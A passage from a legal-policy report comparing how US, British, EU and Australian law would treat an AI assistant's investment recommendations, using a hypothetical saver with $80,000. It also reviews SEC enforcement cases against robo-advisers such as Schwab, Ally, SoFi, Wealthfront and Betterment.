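On balance, the constitutional objection is strong when an assistant gives everyone the same answer and much weaker when it tailors the answer to one user's finances. A provider that personalises its answers also loses the publisher's exclusion, so it is likely to lose both defences. The government could avoid part of the objection by no longer requiring prior permission and relying instead on duties that a court enforces afterwards, such as the duty not to deceive.

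### Three answers to the $80,000 question

Suppose first that ChatGPT gives the woman with $80,000 general information without recommending anything. It explains how share funds and bond funds differ, that people close to retirement often hold fewer shares, and that paying off expensive debt usually comes before investing. The staff accepted that someone who speaks only about securities in general may not be in the business of advising, so replies like this are very unlikely to make OpenAI an adviser. This reply might also help her more than the name of a fund, because it could remind her of her card debt. But if it ended by suggesting that she buy a bond fund, it would have recommended a specific category of securities.

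In the original version of the example, ChatGPT names a fund without knowing anything else about her, and a brokerage ad appears below the reply. This is specific advice, and if ChatGPT gives such replies regularly, OpenAI is in the business of giving it. The ad is probably compensation. OpenAI's best defence would be the publisher's exclusion, since ChatGPT would have told anyone else the same thing. A court might accept that defence if it looked at the model, which millions of people use, but reject it if it looked at the reply, which only she saw.

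AI providers have an incentive not to ask users about their age and debts, because skipping those questions strengthens the providers' claim that they owe no duty at all. A human adviser who skipped them would be in breach of duty. If ChatGPT asked a user when she planned to retire, its answer would probably improve, but OpenAI's legal position would get worse.

Now suppose she has linked her accounts. ChatGPT sees the $6,000 card balance, tells her to pay it off, and names a fund for the remaining $74,000. It has based specific advice on her own finances, as an adviser would, and it would be very hard to call the reply a publication. OpenAI would have to rely on Jiang's argument that nobody paid it for the advice. If the staff's reading of compensation is right, and if ChatGPT gives such answers more than rarely, OpenAI is probably an investment adviser under the Act, despite its statement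 to the contrary. It could stay outside the definition by having ChatGPT use linked accounts to help with budgets and debts but not recommend any security or type of security.

### What officials have said

The SEC could settle much of this itself, since the Act lets it exclude more groups from the definition by rule or order. So far its officials have mostly asked questions. Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, had raised the subject by December 2025. *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* (Regulatory and Compliance, 2025) lists open questions that include whether an AI agent's output is marketing or investment advice, and when an AI system might itself have to register.

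Daly returned to the subject on 3 February 2026, in a speech to the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. He imagined an AI agent that a fund would train on its own offering documents, so investors could ask about fees, strategy or conflicts of interest in plain English. "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" he asked (Tunstall, 2026, *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*). He called such problems "solvable", proposed no rules, and invited firms to bring him ideas.

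Daly was talking about a tool that a regulated firm would provide and could be held responsible for, which is an easier case than ChatGPT. Still, if registration is a question for an agent that explains a single fund, it is a more pressing one for an assistant that chooses among thousands.

In October, the division's director told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That advice is practical for firms that already know they are advisers, but it does not help a company decide whether it is one. On 9 November the SEC held a roundtable on "machine-understandable data" and "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. According to Alois's *SEC And AI* (2026), the announced panels were to cover how market participants use these technologies, the risks and costs, and what the SEC could do to support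 them. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has named two kinds of AI-related fraud that its lawyers are looking for, neither of which is unregistered advice: using AI to dupe people on social media, and failing to disclose a company's own use of AI properly.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about brokerages that let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to trade. In their disclosures, the brokerages state that they do not supervise or audit the agents and may not guarantee that the output is suitable. The lawmakers object that the AI developers have so far worked largely outside securities regulation. An investor who loses money may therefore find that neither the brokerage nor the developer accepts responsibility.

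In the letter, the representatives asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, whether providers of such agents must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts, and whether Congress needs to pass new legislation. They requested written answers by 31 July, and the SEC does not appear to have published any. An answer about trading agents would not automatically cover an assistant that only talks, although the definition of an adviser is the same for both.

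Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to revisit a rule it proposed in 2023 on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and advisers use to guide investors. The SEC withdrew that proposal in June 2025. Reviving it would not resolve the status of general-purpose assistants, because the proposal covered only firms that were already brokers or advisers.

Private lawsuits under the Advisers Act are unlikely to settle whether an assistant's answer counts as investment advice because, under *Transamerica*, a client can recover little beyond her fees. A free user has paid no fees, and a Plus subscriber has paid at most a few hundred dollars a year. Someone who lost $25,000 in an unsuitable fund would have to sue under state law to recover the loss.

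State legislators have concentrated on other professions. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, with exceptions for administrative and similar support to licensed therapists. New York's Senate Bill S7263, introduced in 2025, proposed making a chatbot's owner liable when the chatbot gives a substantive answer that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covered professions such as medicine, psychology, engineering and law, but not investment advice. Under the bill, an owner could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine, which is the defence OpenAI relies on for financial questions.

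## How do Britain, the European Union and Australia draw the line?

In the United States, OpenAI's best arguments for not being an investment adviser concern how it earns its money and whether an answer resembles a publication. British, EU and Australian law allow similar arguments, but the first question under them is what the provider told the customer. The three also differ on how specific and how personal a reply must be to count as regulated advice, so ChatGPT could send the same reply to savers in London and Sydney and give regulated advice only in Sydney.

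### What Britain regulates

Britain licenses activities, whoever carries them out. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, anyone who carries on a regulated activity in the UK by way of business needs authorisation or an exemption. Acting without either is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Treasury decides which activities are regulated, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can only recommend changes. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the FCA's board, Sheldon Mills (2026) noted that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out.

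The relevant activity is advising on investments, which the Regulated Activities Order of 2001 defines as advising an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Telling a saver that a fund is a good choice is therefore advice, while telling her what it charges is information. Because the investment must be particular, a suggestion to buy "a low-cost index fund" is generic and needs no permission. The SEC's staff would probably have called the same suggestion specific advice.

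British firms and regulators usually describe the line as one between advice and guidance. Mills describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and guidance as giving information or narrowing the options without recommending one to that person. This is the rule for most licensed firms because the Treasury narrowed the definition of advice for them in 2018, so that they could help customers more without fear of giving regulated advice by accident.

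Britain's Treasury did not narrow the definition of regulated advice for businesses without a licence. They still need permission to advise on the merits of a particular investment, even if they know nothing about the customer. An unlicensed provider in Britain therefore gains much less than one in the United States by not asking users about their age and debts.

### Targeted support

Only about 9% of British consumers take regulated advice. Fully assessing someone's circumstances is expensive, and a firm that has not done so has good reason to keep its help vague. Since April 2026, licensed firms with the right permission have been able to offer a middle option called targeted support. The firm defines a group of customers with common characteristics, prepares a suggestion that suits the group, and gives it to customers who fit.

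A firm might decide, for example, that customers with a lot of cash, no expensive debts and no need for the money for ten years should consider a certain diversified fund. It would not have to examine all of each customer's finances. The woman with $80,000 would not belong to this group, because she has card debt at 22% and will retire in four years. If the firm checked those two facts, it would have to give her a different suggestion or none. Targeted support is lighter than full advice, but the firm must still ask something before it recommends anything.

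A general-purpose assistant can take account of far more of a user's circumstances than this, and it can do so without a licence if the FCA is right about where the perimeter lies. Licensed firms told Mills that the rules stop them from offering similarly personal support. Mills suggests that the FCA could later adjust targeted support to let firms use AI more individually, if the models become more capable and make fewer errors. Loosening the rules for licensed firms would make competition fairer, but it would not give users of general-purpose assistants any more protection.

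### Do general-purpose chatbots need permission?

The FCA thinks general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal, disputes the FCA's conclusion that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he argues that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny" and tests it by asking several widely available models for financial advice, though he also acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

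The objection has force because the FCA distinguishes tools by their purpose, while the British test concerns what a business does. If Mills's dentist began recommending funds to patients every day and charging for it, the dentist would need authorisation, even though the surgery exists to treat teeth. Similarly, if ChatGPT regularly tells British users which fund to buy, the fact that OpenAI built it to answer questions on every subject does not obviously change the activity.

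Most of the complications come from the Order's exclusions. One covers written advice in a newspaper or magazine, or in a service of regularly updated news or information. It applies only if the principal purpose of the service as a whole, including its advertisements, is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to trade. This exclusion is probably the best legal basis for the FCA's distinction. ChatGPT easily passes the purpose test because most of its conversations have nothing to do with investing, while a dedicated investment chatbot fails it. But it is unclear whether a private reply to one person is part of an "information service" at all. OpenAI would face much the same difficulty with the publisher's exclusion in the United States.

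Another exclusion lets an overseas firm advise British customers who approach it legitimately, provided it does not carry on such activities from a permanent place of business in the UK. A user who opens an app and types a question has arguably approached the firm. How much this exclusion helps a provider depends on what its British offices do.

A third exclusion, for advice given in the course of some other business, looks less promising. The advice has to be a necessary part of the other service, with no separate charge. An accountant handling the sale of a client's company may have to comment on its shares, but ChatGPT can help someone with an essay, a holiday or even a household budget without choosing a fund for them.

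So the breach is less obvious than Fatchett's title implies, but the FCA also needs more legal support for its position than the phrase "general-purpose". That position would be harder to defend if OpenAI brought its personal finance feature to Britain, because a court might then consider the purpose of that feature rather than of ChatGPT as a whole.

### The Mills Review

In the review, published on 6 July 2026, Mills concluded that regulating by activity was still broadly sound and identified three ways AI puts pressure on it, but did not settle the legal question.

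General-purpose assistants can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Someone who follows an authorised adviser's unsuitable recommendation can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms for free, but someone who follows the recommendation of a chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter cannot. Mills notes that ordinary consumer law may sometimes help, but cites a 2025 discussion paper by the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, which found that how well consumer law works depends on the context and that it may need reform.

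A licensed firm must follow rules on suitability and on how it promotes investments. It also owes retail customers the Consumer Duty, a general requirement to act to deliver good outcomes for them. A platform may influence the same decision just as much without having equivalent obligations.

The remaining pressure comes from how assistants make money. Mills lists subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and "preferential routing", or sending users to one provider ahead of others. A broker that earns a commission for introducing a borrower to a lender generally needs permission. An assistant could earn a similar fee during a conversation that began with a question about budgeting, with no separate step to show the user that she had moved from information to a sale. Mills is concerned that such arrangements could become established outside the perimeter before regulators adapt.

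The review found no sign that technology firms were trying to make financial services a core business. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can profit from financial questions without doing so. OpenAI already sells advertising to brokerages in the United States.

Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose models outside its regulatory perimeter and finish within three to six months, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary applies in a conversation, whether a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business", and how the rules on promoting and arranging investments apply when one exchange leads to another.

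Mills did not propose extending the regulatory perimeter now, as Kirk, Toms and colleagues point out in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*. After the review, the FCA would choose between amending its guidance, recommending a change to the government and keeping the current approach.

Mills also pointed to a less drastic option than full licensing, the Designated Activities Regime. It lets the Treasury place an activity under the FCA's rules without requiring every business that carries it out to be fully authorised. The Treasury could in principle designate investment recommendations by AI systems and have the FCA write a few duties for them, such as asking about debts first or disclosing referral fees. That would suit a company whose product answers questions on every subject much better than the whole rulebook for investment firms.

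### The regulator asks for disclaimers

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech at a Bloomberg event by Jessica Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reported that the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said the answer on the perimeter was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

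Rusu called on AI providers to use "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to help people understand the limits of their models' answers (quoted in Grice (2026), *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline. Its survey had found that many young investors wrongly believe AI-generated financial information is regulated.

Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If the FCA holds to that, it has dropped one of Mills's three options, recommending a perimeter change to the government, before any perimeter review has reported. The FCA did not appear to have published one by early December. The other two options are to rewrite the guidance or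 leave things as they are.

The request for disclaimers makes sense if the FCA is right that chatbots are outside the perimeter, because users can then learn from a good disclaimer that they have no ombudsman to turn to. If Fatchett is right, the same disclaimer would mislead them by presenting a breach of the licensing rules as a limit on the service. Providers have also used disclaimers for years, and the request gives them little reason to change because it sets no standard wording or deadline.

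The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and was stricter about AI agents, which can carry out transactions as well as talk. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) gives the details. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from authorisation. The activities that may require it include financial advice, financial promotions and credit broking. The FCA repeated its request for disclaimers and added that providers should back them with operational safeguards. It also warned that it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

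Some products may need permission at launch, while others may need it only later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an app that at first only presents financial information, then gains functions that bring it within the regulatory perimeter. OpenAI plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, an addition that would raise the question of credit broking in Britain.

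The FCA conceded that the legal questions are harder when a model relies on personalised context. This is in tension with its October position. If personal context can complicate an agent's status, it can also complicate that of a chatbot that only answers questions, because giving advice has never required carrying out the trade.

### The EU's definition of a personal recommendation

In the European Union, MiFID II defines investment advice as providing personal recommendations to a client about transactions in financial instruments. Article 9 of a 2017 regulation that supplements it explains what "personal" means. A firm makes a personal recommendation when all of these are true:

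- It addresses someone as an investor or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.
- It recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular financial instrument.
- It presents that step as suitable for the person, or bases it on a consideration of her circumstances.
- It does not issue the recommendation exclusively to the public.

The previous version of the last condition was more lenient for online services because it also excluded recommendations that a firm issued exclusively through distribution channels. The 2017 regulation dropped the reference to distribution channels. According to its preamble, a recommendation made over the internet can be personal, such as an email to a specific person. A chatbot's reply to one user is much closer to that email than to an article on a website.

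A firm meets the third condition for a personal recommendation if it presents a fund as right for the client, even if it never looked at her circumstances. Otherwise, an adviser could escape the rules by being careless. A firm also meets the condition if it uses her circumstances, even if it never calls the fund "suitable".

In 2010 the Committee of European Securities Regulators published questions and answers on the definition of advice, which accepted that a firm can help to show what it is doing by stating clearly that it is not offering advice. But the committee said that if the firm tells a client a product would suit her needs, a disclaimer is unlikely to stop that from counting as advice. Its successor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), took the same approach in a 2023 briefing for national supervisors. Neither document binds a court, but the national authorities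 that license investment firms work from them.

One of MiFID II's exemptions would give a provider a better defence. It covers people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, if nobody specifically pays them for the advice. Unlike the British exclusion, it does not require the advice to be a necessary part of the other service. OpenAI could argue that it sells a general assistant and that no user pays extra for an answer about funds. This is close to Jiang's argument about compensation under US law, but the European wording supports it better because "specifically remunerated" is narrower than the SEC staff's "any economic benefit". The exemption would no longer fit if the provider sold a separate finance plan or took a commission when a user bought the fund.

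ESMA has made two statements on AI and investing, and neither settles whether a general-purpose assistant needs a licence. In the first, issued in May 2024, ESMA told licensed firms that their duty to act in the client's best interest applies in full when they use AI, and that management remains responsible for decisions whether a person or a machine makes them. The warning also covered staff who use tools such as ChatGPT at work, with or without the firm's approval.

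The second, in March 2025, was for the public. ESMA warned that AI tools can give investors inaccurate or outdated information, and that publicly available tools may lack authorisation and so not be bound to act in the user's interest. This is useful to savers, but ESMA did not say whether ChatGPT lacks authorisation because it needs none or because its provider never applied.

### The Westpac telephone calls

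In *Westpac Securities Administration v ASIC* (2021), Australia's highest court ruled on a company that told a customer its advice was general and then talked to her about her own money. Chatbots present a very similar case. ASIC, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, regulates the country's financial services.

Australian employers must pay into a retirement fund, called superannuation, for most workers. People who change jobs often end up with several accounts. Between 2013 and 2016, two companies in the Westpac banking group ran a campaign to persuade customers to move money from other superannuation funds into their Westpac accounts. The companies wrote to customers offering to search for their other accounts, then telephoned them. The campaign brought in almost A$650 million. ASIC based its case on calls to 15 customers.

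Near the start of each call, the caller said the conversation would be general and would not take account of the customer's personal needs. The caller then asked what the customer hoped to gain by combining the accounts. Customers typically said they wanted to pay lower fees or have everything in one place. The caller agreed that these were good reasons, sometimes adding that other people felt the same, and offered to arrange the transfer during the call. Nobody checked whether the transfer was a good idea for the customer, who could, for example, have lost life insurance that came with an old account by closing it.

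Under section 766B of the Corporations Act 2001, financial product advice is a recommendation or opinion intended to influence a decision about a particular financial product or a class of products. The advice is personal if the provider has considered one or more of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. All other advice is general. The difference mattered to Westpac because a company that gives personal advice to retail clients must act in their best interests, and Westpac had not tried to do that on the calls.

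The trial judge classed the calls as general advice. An appeal court disagreed, and the High Court unanimously upheld its decision in February 2021. Westpac had argued that "considering" a customer's objectives meant weighing them properly, as a real adviser would, and that no reasonable customer would expect this from a short, free sales call that began with a warning. The High Court held instead that "one or more" means a single objective is enough, and that considering it means taking account of it, even if not thoroughly or well. The test in the Act is also what a reasonable person *might* expect, which is easier to prove than what she *would* expect.

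On that reading, the calls gave personal advice, since each caller had asked about the customer's aims and used them to recommend the transfer. The warning did not change this, because it came first and the rest of the conversation contradicted it. Under Westpac's reading, a company could have avoided the duty to advise people properly by giving them poor advice.

An assistant can easily repeat the pattern by asking whether a user cares more about growth or safety and, when she says safety, naming a fund that it describes as safe. The test is met if a reasonable user might expect the assistant to have taken her aims into account, so nobody has to decide whether a language model can "consider" anything. A user who has just answered the assistant's question probably would expect that. The Act's best-interests provisions also already treat whoever offers personal advice through a computer program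 as the provider of that advice.

In Australia, a warning that says "this is general advice only" also does not by itself remove the need for a licence. General advice requires a licence too, and the Act requires licensed firms to attach a warning to it. Newspapers and broadcasters are exempt for general advice if advising is not their main purpose. An AI provider might try to claim a similar exemption, but it would not cover personal advice.

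### The $80,000 question in three legal systems

Suppose the woman with $80,000 lived in Britain, the European Union or Australia. In the original example, she types one sentence and ChatGPT names a fund with a disclaimer. In another version, she has linked her accounts, so ChatGPT sees her card debt before it recommends anything. It might then name a fund or only tell her to choose "a low-cost index fund".

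| | Names a fund after her one sentence | Sees her accounts, suggests "a low-cost index fund" | Sees her accounts, names a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Regulated advice on the wording of the law, unless an exclusion applies; the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit | Probably not regulated, because it is too generic | Regulated advice on the same terms, with a weaker claim to be an information service |
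| European Union | Uncertain; depends on whether the reply presents the fund as suitable for her | Not a personal recommendation, because it concerns no particular instrument | Personal recommendation, unless the exemption for other professional activities applies |
| Australia | At least general advice, and possibly personal | Personal advice, because a class of products is enough | Personal advice |

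In the EU and Australia, the disclaimer is most likely to work in the first column, where she has told ChatGPT only that she has $80,000 and wants a fund. A prominent statement that ChatGPT has not considered her situation would be accurate, and a reasonable person might believe it. The disclaimer could still fail if the reply said "With $80,000 to invest, your best option is this fund", because that uses a fact about her finances and presents the fund as right for her.

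In the last column, a disclaimer that the answer took no account of her circumstances would be false. In Britain, such a disclaimer makes little difference in any column, because an unlicensed provider's advice can count as regulated even if the provider knows nothing about the customer.

The three systems disagree most about the middle column. A low-cost index fund that holds only shares exposes her to the same fall in the market whether or not ChatGPT names the company that runs it. Australian law treats the recommendation as advice about her retirement money, while British and EU law would let the provider make it without a licence.

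## What have regulators penalised automated advisers for?

The SEC has been penalising robo-advisers since 2018, and its orders are the best evidence of how an adviser's duties apply when a client deals with a program. But the firms were all registered advisers, so the orders help show what OpenAI would owe if it were an adviser, not whether it is one. The firms also settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

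### From questionnaire to portfolio

Most robo-advisers begin with an online questionnaire about the client's age, income and goals, when she will need the money, and how she would react if the market fell. The software converts her answers into a risk score and uses it to choose among portfolios that the firm designed in advance. Betterment, one of the largest firms, recommends a split between shares and bonds based on the client's reported goals (SEC, *In the Matter of Betterment LLC*, 2023). The portfolios consist mainly of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors can buy and sell like shares. The firm then usually manages the account without asking the client to approve each trade.

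Suppose the woman with $80,000 used such a service. She enters her age, 61, and her retirement date, and the software puts $32,000 (40%) in shares and $48,000 (60%) in bonds. If shares rise 25% and bonds don't change in value, she has $40,000 in shares out of $88,000, or about 45%. The software then sells $4,800 of shares and buys bonds to restore the 40/60 split.

A robo-adviser would catch her retirement date, which ChatGPT missed, because it asks every client the same questions. It could easily miss her credit card debt, since many questionnaires do not ask about debts. Firms also use the answers differently. FINRA reported in 2016 that seven digital advisers, given the same hypothetical 27-year-old saving for retirement, recommended portfolios with between 51% and 90% in shares.

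### What the SEC's staff looked for

In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance that treats robo-advisers as fiduciaries and covers disclosure, suitability and compliance (Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs in on Robo-Advisers*). The staff had noticed that some firms based their advice almost entirely on a client questionnaire, and that some questionnaires gave clients no room to add context. They suggested that firms consider whether the questions were clear and gathered enough information to support a recommendation, and how the software handled contradictory answers. For instance, if a client said she wanted the highest possible growth but could not bear any loss, the program could prompt her to reconsider or pass her answers to an employee. If a firm let clients choose a portfolio other than the one it recommended, it could explain the reasons for its recommendation.

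The staff wanted firms to disclose how the algorithm worked, what assumptions and information it used, and when a human might override it. A firm should not imply it was offering a complete financial plan if it ignored the client's debts or taxes. The staff also suggested showing clients the most important disclosures before they signed up, for instance in pop-up boxes.

A general-purpose assistant is in some ways better equipped than a questionnaire to meet these expectations, because it can ask follow-up questions, accept context in the user's own words and point out contradictions. But it has no fixed list of questions to ask before it answers, so it may not ask any.

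In a 2016 policy statement, the Massachusetts Securities Division argued that fully automated advisers might be inherently unable to meet a fiduciary's obligations, partly because they did so little to investigate a client's circumstances. It doubted that a questionnaire could ever be enough, though the SEC's staff evidently thought that good design could solve the problem. The Division also objected that some automated advisers disclaimed a fiduciary's obligations in their contracts.

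The SEC's examiners then reviewed firms' practices and published the results in *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Almost every firm they examined received a deficiency letter, according to BCLP's *The SEC Declares "You All Fail"* (2021). Such a letter lists problems for the firm to fix and carries no penalty. Some firms relied on only a few facts about each client, and the examiners doubted that these were enough to show that the advice was suitable. Many had no policies for checking that their algorithms performed as intended or that rebalancing matched what they had told clients (CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*). The examiners also found incomplete disclosure of fees and conflicts, and hedge clauses that might be inconsistent with fiduciary duty.

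Many of the firms also had registration problems, according to Sidley's *SEC Identifies Deficiencies From its Electronic Investment Advice Initiative* (2021). They had registered with the SEC under a rule for advisers that use software on an interactive website to give advice based on what each client enters, and some did not qualify. A company that wanted to offer regulated advice through a chatbot could probably use the same rule.

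Britain's FCA found similar weaknesses when it reviewed automated investment services in 2018. Many firms did not properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives or ability to bear losses. The FCA published its findings as guidance for the industry and did not name the firms.

### The penalties

SEC (2018) announced the first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers, Wealthfront and Hedgeable, on the same day in December 2018. These and six later cases show the range of conduct that the SEC has penalised:

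| Firm | Year | Main wrong | Effect on clients | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgeable | 2018 | Misleading performance figures | No loss quantified | $80,000 |
| Wealthfront | 2018 | False claim about monitoring accounts | Fewer tax losses to use in the year | $250,000 |
| SoFi Wealth | 2021 | Hidden conflict, and no regard for tax | About $1.4 million in taxable gains | $300,000 |
| Schwab | 2022 | Hidden conflict and misleading disclosures | Lower returns under most market conditions | $187 million |
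| Betterment | 2023 | Service did not work as described | About $4 million in lost potential tax benefits | $9 million |
| Delphia | 2024 | False claims about AI | No loss quantified | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | 2024 | False claims about AI, and a hedge clause | No loss quantified | $175,000 |
| Ally Invest | 2026 | Hidden conflict | No loss quantified | $500,000 |

All eight firms settled charges under the Advisers Act's antifraud provisions. In several cases the SEC also charged the firm with lacking adequate written policies to prevent the main violation.

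### How Schwab decided how much cash its clients should hold

Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and charged no advisory fee. The service chose a mix of ETFs based on the client's goals, time horizon and attitude to risk. It also kept part of every portfolio in cash, from about 6% for the boldest clients to about 30% for the most cautious.

Schwab made its money from clients' cash. It moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the lower interest it paid clients. The bank therefore earned more when the portfolios held more cash.

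Until November 2018, Schwab's official disclosures said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in clients' robo-adviser portfolios, and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would make clients less money while exposing them to the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said that Schwab actually based the amount of cash on "how much money the company wanted to make".

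A cautious investor may have good reason to hold cash, but Schwab's analysis showed that a different mix of assets could have given clients the same protection and a better return.

Suppose the woman with $80,000 held 20% of her portfolio, or $16,000, in cash, and other safe investments would have paid two percentage points more. She would lose $320 a year, or 0.4% of her account. Wealthfront's advisory fee was 0.25%, or $200 on the same account. The free service would therefore have cost her more, and the charge would not have appeared on any statement.

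Three Schwab subsidiaries paid about $52 million in disgorgement (the return of improper gains) and interest, and a $135 million penalty. The SEC said the money would go to harmed clients. Schwab responded that cash was part of any sound investment strategy and that it did not hide that it earned revenue from the service. Both statements can be true, but neither addresses the SEC's charge, which concerned the reason Schwab gave for the amount of cash.

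Clients' total losses are harder to estimate. In a class action, some clients alleged that the cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in missed market gains. That figure depends heavily on the years chosen, since shares rose strongly while the service was new. A federal judge in California dismissed the case the week before the settlement, holding that a 1998 law on securities class actions kept the court from hearing it (InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*). Clients cannot claim damages under the Advisers Act, so the dismissal closed one of their few other routes to compensation.

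The Schwab case is the most useful for thinking about steering by an AI assistant, because the firm's financial interest shaped the recommendation itself. Users can recognise an advertisement placed below an answer. Schwab's clients could see the cash in their accounts but could not find out why there was so much of it, and the portfolios looked sensible. The SEC could rely on the firm's internal analyses, but if a provider's commercial interest influenced how it trained a language model, investigators might have no single number like Schwab's cash percentage to trace.

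### A similar arrangement at Ally

In September 2019, Ally Invest began offering a robo-adviser account that charged no advisory fee and kept 30% of each client's money in cash. For the next three years it recommended this account by default to clients opening a robo-adviser account. It marketed the account partly to attract novice investors.

Ally earned money from clients' cash less directly than Schwab did. An outside broker held the cash, deposited it at various banks, including Ally's own, and paid part of the interest it collected to Ally's brokerage arm. Ally's bank also earned money by lending out its share of the deposits. Ally told clients that the cash was a valuable buffer against risk. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) that Ally did not tell them it had chosen to keep 30% in cash partly to make up for charging no advisory fee.

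Ally had also told clients that it managed their portfolios according to Modern Portfolio Theory, a method of finding the mix of investments with the best expected return for a given amount of risk, but it used the method only for the 70% not in cash. Ally corrected that statement in October 2022 but did not disclose the conflict of interest until August 2025, more than three years after Schwab settled.

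The SEC did not find that Ally's clients had lost money. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* concludes that the SEC under Paul Atkins will still pursue negligent failures to disclose without evidence of financial harm. It also cites a 2025 appeals court ruling that advisers must disclose only material conflicts, those that would matter to a reasonable investor. A firm in Ally's position might use that ruling to contest a case, but it would struggle to argue that its reason for allocating 30% of a client's portfolio as it did was immaterial.

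### SoFi moves its clients into its own funds

In April 2019 SoFi Wealth sold other companies' ETFs from about 20,000 client accounts and put the proceeds into two new ETFs that its parent company had launched. According to SEC (2021), SoFi did not tell clients that it preferred its parent's funds, wanted to use them to promote its brand, or planned to use clients' money to make the new funds more attractive to the market. It had told clients only that their portfolios "may" include SoFi funds, although its investment committee had already chosen them.

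SoFi had waived the management fees on the new funds, so it earned nothing from them directly. The SEC still found a conflict of interest because SoFi could end the waiver later and free funds were good publicity, according to a summary of the order on JD Supra. By the same reasoning, an AI provider could have a conflict if it favoured a partner's fund, even if it took no commission.

The sales also created taxable gains for about three-quarters of the clients. InvestmentNews' *SoFi fined $300,000 by SEC over proprietary fund sales* (2021) reports about $772,000 in short-term gains and $662,000 in long-term gains. The gains averaged under $100 per affected client, and the tax would have been a fraction of that. SoFi reimbursed clients after the investigation began.

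Although the amounts were small, this part of the case is important because the SEC found a breach of the duty of care. SoFi had not checked how the trades would affect its clients' taxes. It had disclosed that its algorithms did not consider any client's tax situation, but the SEC did not accept that as an excuse. An AI provider may therefore not be protected by a general warning about what its assistant does not consider. However, SoFi had not only given advice but also used its authority to trade in its clients' accounts, and they had no chance to consult anyone before the sale.

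### Promises that the software did not keep

Regulators have penalised both Wealthfront and Betterment over tax-loss harvesting, a popular selling point for robo-advisers. If a fund that cost a client $10,000 falls to $8,000, the software sells it and buys a similar fund. The client stays invested and has a $2,000 loss to set against taxable gains. But if the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale, the sale counts as a wash sale and the client cannot use the loss that year.

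Wealthfront claimed that it monitored all of its clients' accounts to avoid wash sales, but for more than three years it did not, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). At least 31% of the accounts in its tax-loss harvesting programme had wash sales. The effect was modest, since wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses that Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016.

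Wealthfront had also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring clients, based on how much each new client deposited, without making the required disclosures. It retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without mentioning their financial interest.

Betterment's failures involved several changes and errors that added up:

- In January 2016 it began checking accounts for losses every other day but went on telling clients that it checked daily. About 25,000 clients lost some $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.
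- From September 2017 it restricted harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with another manager's, and did not explain this to them. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million.
- Two coding errors switched the service off for about 760 accounts that had asked for it. At least 700 of them lost about $1.1 million, or roughly $1,570 each.

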